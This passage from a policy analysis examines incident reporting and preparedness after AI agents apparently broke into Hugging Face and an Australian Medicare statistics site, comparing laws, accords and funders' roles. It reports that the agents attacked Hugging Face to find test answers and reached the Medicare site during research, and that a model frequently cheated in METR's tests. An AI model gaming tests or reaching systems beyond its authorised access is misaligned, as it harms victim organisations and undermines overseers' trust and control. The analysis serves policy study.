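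Australia does not yet require AI companies to report incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, an article in the Czech trade press, gives the impression that the matter is settled. It describes a duty to report misbehaving models and cyber incidents immediately, and a new regulator that could test models and impose penalties. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, and until then companies decide whether to report incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty.

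Cyprus Mail reports that Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said governments should first consider enforcing existing laws, such as those against breaking into computers. This could work faster than passing new ones. Existing laws may be harder to apply where they require criminal intent, since OpenAI says it never meant its agent to break into computers. The Australian government is also considering changes to its criminal law, including an offence of failing to prevent such incidents.

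Several other arrangements already exist or have at least been announced. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Who tells or checks whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operating, with enforcement since August 2026 | Developers report to the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Operating since January 2026 | Developers report to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Developers will report to the state |
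| Australian legislation | Planned for 2027 | Not yet settled |
| US–China incident channel | Announced in September 2026 | Each government would contact the other |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Outside auditors and board committees check companies |

None of the laws now in force clearly covers what happened to Australia. Under these laws, incident reports go to the government that passed them, which may not be the victim's. An American developer could report an incident to California on time, and an affected health ministry abroad could still learn of it from the news. Governments could fix this by agreeing to pass reports on, or by requiring developers to notify victims directly.

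The US–China channel is meant to carry warnings between governments. The United States announced it on 25 September, along with regular talks on advanced AI, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. Officials identified the need for such a channel in all four runs of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercise. Until the two sides at least test the channel, it is best treated as an agreement to build one, because the announcement doesn't show that somebody will answer at any hour or that either government will admit to an accident.

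The White House accord does less for emergencies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's internal tests lacked the monitoring the company used elsewhere. But these measures are mostly preventive, and the government can't enforce them. The accord's value depends on whom the companies hire as auditors and what the auditors may publish.

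### What the trends had shown

A security manager who followed the trends had good reason to expect that AI agents would soon be able to hack real organisations. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every few months, and OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests also gave some warning about motive.

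The manager would still have struggled to predict where or when agents would attack. Agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might have the answers to a test, and the Medicare site because one of them was researching health spending. A list of likely targets would probably have ranked power stations and banks far above a website of medical statistics. One of the METR investigators, who studies AI risk professionally, titled her account of the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), so the details were evidently not obvious in advance even to specialists.

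Trends were therefore a good reason to fund defences against AI hacking, and could help decide how strong those defences should be. They couldn't show that Services Australia should watch its statistics portal on the morning of 19 June, so the agency needed monitoring on every system, including routine ones, and staff who could respond to any alert.

The incidents are weak evidence for much more than this, because we know about them mainly through companies that investigated themselves and chose to publish. A laboratory that reviews billions of runs will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, so the number it discloses is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. The cases are also little help in estimating how often victims notice. Hugging Face noticed and Services Australia didn't, but even if those two were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of victims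 who notice would run from about 1% to 99%.

These cases also don't establish how money should be split. OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on evaluators or on monitoring before July, and the Australian government paid for much of its response from its ordinary cybersecurity budget. Both organisations were missing some cheap preparations, but we can't tell whether they should have moved 5% or 30% of their effort.

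### Which actor should hold which preparation

The three actors differ most clearly in speed. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and only the laboratory could have acted during it. OpenAI now expects its staff to decide whether to pause within 30 minutes of a severe alert. Services Australia took five days to confirm an incident after receiving the email, and Coefficient Giving cites a grant it made in 12 days as an example of its new speed.

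Laboratories are therefore the right place for continuous monitoring of models and for people with the authority to stop them. No outside body has the same access, and by the time one stepped in, it would be too late for stopping a model to help. But a laboratory shouldn't be the only judge of its own response. On 27 June OpenAI had all the information it needed to stop the test and made the wrong decision, and nobody outside the company could have overruled it.

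Governments are better placed to require reports, pass warnings to victims and give investigators access that a company would rather refuse. They also have to defend their own systems, since they can't count on the developer to notice an attack. Cyber agencies already have much of this capacity, so a government may get more from connecting AI companies to them than from building a separate AI emergency service. New laws take longer, and Australia will have waited at least six months after the Medicare access before it even introduces one.

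Funders can't respond during an attack, but they can pay for people whom others will need afterwards. METR and Redwood could send investigators to OpenAI within weeks because they already employed people with relevant skills and some independence from the company. Building such a group takes years. Coefficient Giving first funded the training programme now called MATS in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when the programme was a student side project. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and says over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

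Nobody in 2019 could have known that an investigation in the summer of 2026 would need people with these skills. A foundation can fund skills before anyone knows when they will be needed, and it doesn't need a commercial reason or an act of parliament to do so. It can also provide bridging money when another funder fails, as Open Philanthropy did for some FTX grantees, if it has enough uncommitted money and enough staff to decide who gets it.
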